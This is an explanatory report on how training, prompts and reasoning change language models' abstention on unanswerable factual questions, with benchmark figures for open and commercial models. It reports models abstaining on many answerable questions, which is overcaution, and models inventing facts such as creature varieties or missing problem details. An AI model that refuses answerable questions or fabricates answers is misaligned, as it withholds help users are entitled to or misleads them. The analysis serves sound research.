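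Much of Abstain-R1's caution came from its prompt. The researchers prompted it with the template from its training. When they gave the same template to the original Qwen2.5-3B, which had no abstention training, that model declined 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. The template therefore accounts for 40 of the 52 points by which Abstain-R1 exceeded the original in declining unanswerable questions, and for almost all of its drop in attempts at answerable ones. The training added the other 12 points of correct abstention and lowered attempts by about 3 points.

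Abstain-R1 was also 11 points more accurate than the original on the questions it attempted. The template could explain that gain too, since the researchers don't report the original's accuracy with the template. Abstain-R1 was trained to answer without documents, so this test differed from its training as much as it did from the Trust-Align models' training.

A prompt can make ordinary models just as cautious. The researchers took a prompt from another benchmark that required answers based only on the supplied text, and tried it on six openly available models in nine configurations. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. This test was harsher because the models received a single passage, which was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions.

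The researchers conclude that fine-tuning moves models along an existing trade-off between attempting and abstaining without improving on it. They define the trade-off by the best results among 40 configurations of other models. This standard is weak at low attempt rates because only one configuration attempted fewer than 92% of the answerable questions. The original models also started well below the standard. The original Qwen2.5-3B declined 35.7% of the unanswerable questions, while the best configuration at about the same attempt rate declined 73.7%. Comparing the trained models with confidence-filtered versions of the originals at the same coverage would better test what the training added.

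### Accuracy and abstention across models

The 40 configurations come from 27 models, 13 of which the researchers ran both with and without "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Across these configurations, there was almost no relation between how many of the unanswerable questions a model declined and how accurate it was on the answerable questions it attempted (rank correlation −0.07, *p* = 0.68).

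Models that abstained well tended to have slightly lower overall accuracy, but this relation was also too weak to rule out chance (−0.28, *p* = 0.08). It became marginally significant after the researchers adjusted for release date (−0.33, *p* = 0.04). They warn against reading either result as cause and effect, because they compared different systems, and two configurations of one model aren't independent. In their view, the figures show neither that correct abstention inevitably lowers accuracy nor that it leaves accuracy unchanged.

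The test is also poorly suited to showing a benefit. It measures attempted-answer accuracy only on the answerable questions, so inventing a number for copper horse armour doesn't lower a model's accuracy. Nearly all the configurations also attempted more than 92% of the answerable questions, so they withheld too few answers for filtering to change their accuracy much.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception, and it allows a comparison within one model. It attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions without thinking and 96.0% with it. Its accuracy on attempted questions was nearly the same, at 72.2% without thinking and 72.6% with it, but its overall accuracy was 56.8% without thinking and 69.7% with it. The extra abstentions therefore lowered overall accuracy by 13 points without improving accuracy on the questions it attempted. They did help on the unanswerable questions, of which the model declined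 87.7% without thinking and 73.7% with it. Thinking can also improve answers, so without it the model may have tended to abstain on questions it would have gotten wrong, but answered the remaining questions less accurately.

How often a model abstains also depends on the system around it. Without documents, the 40 configurations declined an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. Giving them five passages raised this to 56.4%. When the models could request more passages, the rate fell to 46.4%, while overall accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than a percentage point.

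One question was about the varieties of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. Answering from memory, OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS 120B invented three varieties. When given five passages, it correctly abstained. After further searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube and treated the two creatures as the same. The model's weights were identical in all three runs, so a difference in abstention between two products does not necessarily come from a difference in training.

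### Training for accuracy can reduce abstention

Developers can also lower a model's tendency to abstain without intending to. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. Some of these had no known answer, and others had a false premise or a missing detail, such as a question about how much of a drug to give a dog that didn't state the dog's weight. The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem, which is a broader definition than declining for lack of knowledge.

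Their models included Tülu 3, a series whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The developers started from a pretrained Llama 3.1 and applied supervised fine-tuning, then training on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on mathematics and instructions with checkable results. The researchers also compared two models fine-tuned for reasoning with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The table gives averages over the datasets, in percent.

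| Model | Accuracy | Unanswerable questions with an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 42 | 44 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 65 | 43 |
| after preference pairs | 74 | 53 |
| after reinforcement learning | 75 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained | 50 | 49 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 70 | 57 |
| after preference pairs | 79 | 67 |
| after reinforcement learning | 79 | 66 |
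| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, from the same model | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1, from the same model | 80 | 43 |

Reasoning training raised two models' accuracy by 3 and 5 points and lowered their abstention on unanswerable questions by 20 and 28 points. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects the models had been trained on most. Kirichenko and colleagues had deleted necessary facts from some of those questions, and the models often made up the missing facts. The written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers did. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one set of mathematics problems.

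Kirichenko and colleagues also describe the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 as harmful to abstention, but the averages fell by only 1 or 2 points. They suggest that rewards for checkable answers bias models towards definite replies. The accuracy-only controls in earlier experiments, which nearly stopped abstaining, are consistent with this explanation, but the small change in Tülu 3 is weak support for it.

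Accuracy and abstention can improve together. Preference training raised accuracy by about 9 points and abstention by about 10 points in both Tülu models. Supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy more than any other stage but had little effect on abstention in the smaller model. It also reduced abstention on questions with missing context, possibly because the training data contained few such questions.

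The *DeclineCraft* results complicate the finding about reasoning. Turning on thinking, without changing the weights, lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points when the models had no documents. When they had documents, the overall average hardly changed, because the average rose by 11.6 points among the six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount among the other seven.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of abstention. More than half of the abstentions that the models lost by thinking without documents became claims that the thing in question didn't exist. Kirichenko and colleagues would often count such a reply as an abstention, since it challenges the question. When *DeclineCraft* counted these denials as abstentions too, its findings about thinking changed.

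### Published scores of commercial models

Published figures for commercial models are usually totals of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, produces such totals with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of about 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, the same values as the ternary reward. The company reports the average on a scale from −100 to 100. Subtracting a model's score from its accuracy therefore gives its share of wrong answers, which can be used with accuracy to calculate attempted-answer accuracy.

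The table gives the results of this calculation for several models, in percent. "Neither" covers abstentions and partial answers. Because the published figures are whole numbers, the calculated shares can be off by about one percentage point.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Neither | Attempted-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 56 | 40 | 4 | 58 |
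| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 61 | 24 | 15 | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93 |

According to Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many questions correctly as its predecessor and gave far fewer wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate than either, but Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 20, compared with 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it rarely abstained.

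Anthropic's Claude models answer 72% to 76% of the questions they attempt correctly and abstain on fairly few, so most of their advantage over GPT-5.5 could come from knowing more. According to Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 gave 8 more right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the first version of the test, the highest score on that version. Artificial Analysis did not list it among the three most accurate entries, so it got at most about 65% of the questions right. It therefore got at most about 21% wrong, and at least about 75% of the answers it attempted were correct.

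The October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the earlier version. The company published some of the questions and kept others private. Across 86 models, scores on the published and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that training on the published questions inflated the results.

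Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads this version with a score of 54. The table row combines that score with the company's "hallucination rate" of 11%, which is wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't right, rather than by all questions. If *a* is accuracy, then *a* − 0.11(1 − *a*) = 0.54, so *a* is about 59%. The row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

Carbon is right on 93% of the questions it attempts, compared with 76% for Claude Fable 5.1. Per hundred questions, Carbon gives about 17 fewer wrong answers but also about 9 fewer right ones. Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who would accept two extra wrong answers to get one more right answer. Filtering out Fable 5.1's low-confidence answers might also narrow the accuracy gap. To match Carbon's accuracy at the same coverage, the filter would have to withhold about 27 answers per hundred questions, about 17 of them wrong.

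A second Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 4%. Its score is not among the top three, so it is at most about 46, which means its accuracy is at most about 48%. It must have left at least about half of the questions without a full answer. On the first version of the test, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had a hallucination rate of 1%, probably because it declined almost everything it couldn't answer.

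This way of calculating the rate can also make a more knowledgeable model look worse. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, but Fable 5's hallucination rate was about 63%, compared with 49% for Gemini. The denominator excludes correct answers, and Fable 5 had more of them, so its wrong answers were divided by a smaller number.

Developers publish similar figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 100Q-Hard, the company's internal set of difficult factual questions. Mythos Preview got 60.1% right, said it was unsure on 12.9%, and got the remaining 27.0% wrong, so its attempted-answer accuracy was 69%. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right, and greater caution cannot have produced the 19-point rise.

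Some refusal figures in system cards concern safety refusals rather than abstention. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests.

### Why the totals can't isolate abstention training

The totals for the two Gemini 3 models are weak evidence of why the newer one gave fewer wrong answers. Per hundred questions, it abstained on about 19 more than its predecessor, and gave 18 fewer wrong answers and only one fewer right answer. It might have withheld 18 of its predecessor's wrong answers and one right answer, and kept all the others. The whole gain would then come from well-chosen abstentions.

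But the same totals could have arisen in a very different way. Suppose the newer model corrected 10 of its predecessor's wrong answers, then abstained on 11 questions its predecessor had answered correctly and 8 it had answered incorrectly. Right answers would go from 56 to 55, wrong answers from 40 to 22, and abstentions from 4 to 23, as in the table. The predecessor would have been right on 58% of the newly declined questions, the same as its accuracy on all the questions it attempted, so the newer model would have chosen its abstentions no better than chance. The entire gain in accuracy on attempted questions would come from the 10 corrected answers.

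Distinguishing these two cases requires results for individual questions, and even those would not show which part of the training was responsible, because a developer may change the model's size, its pretraining data and several stages of fine-tuning between releases. Among the 20 openly available models in *DeclineCraft*, larger ones were more accurate, but size had no significant relation to correct abstention. A larger model can therefore have higher attempted-answer accuracy without abstaining any differently.

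Leaderboard scores also depend on the test settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 37 on AA-Omniscience at its highest reasoning effort and 35 at the next level down. The entry for Claude Fable 5 lists Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so some of its answers may have come from that model. To isolate the effect of abstention training, a developer would have to test the same model before and after that training, with the same prompt and settings, and publish the results for each question.
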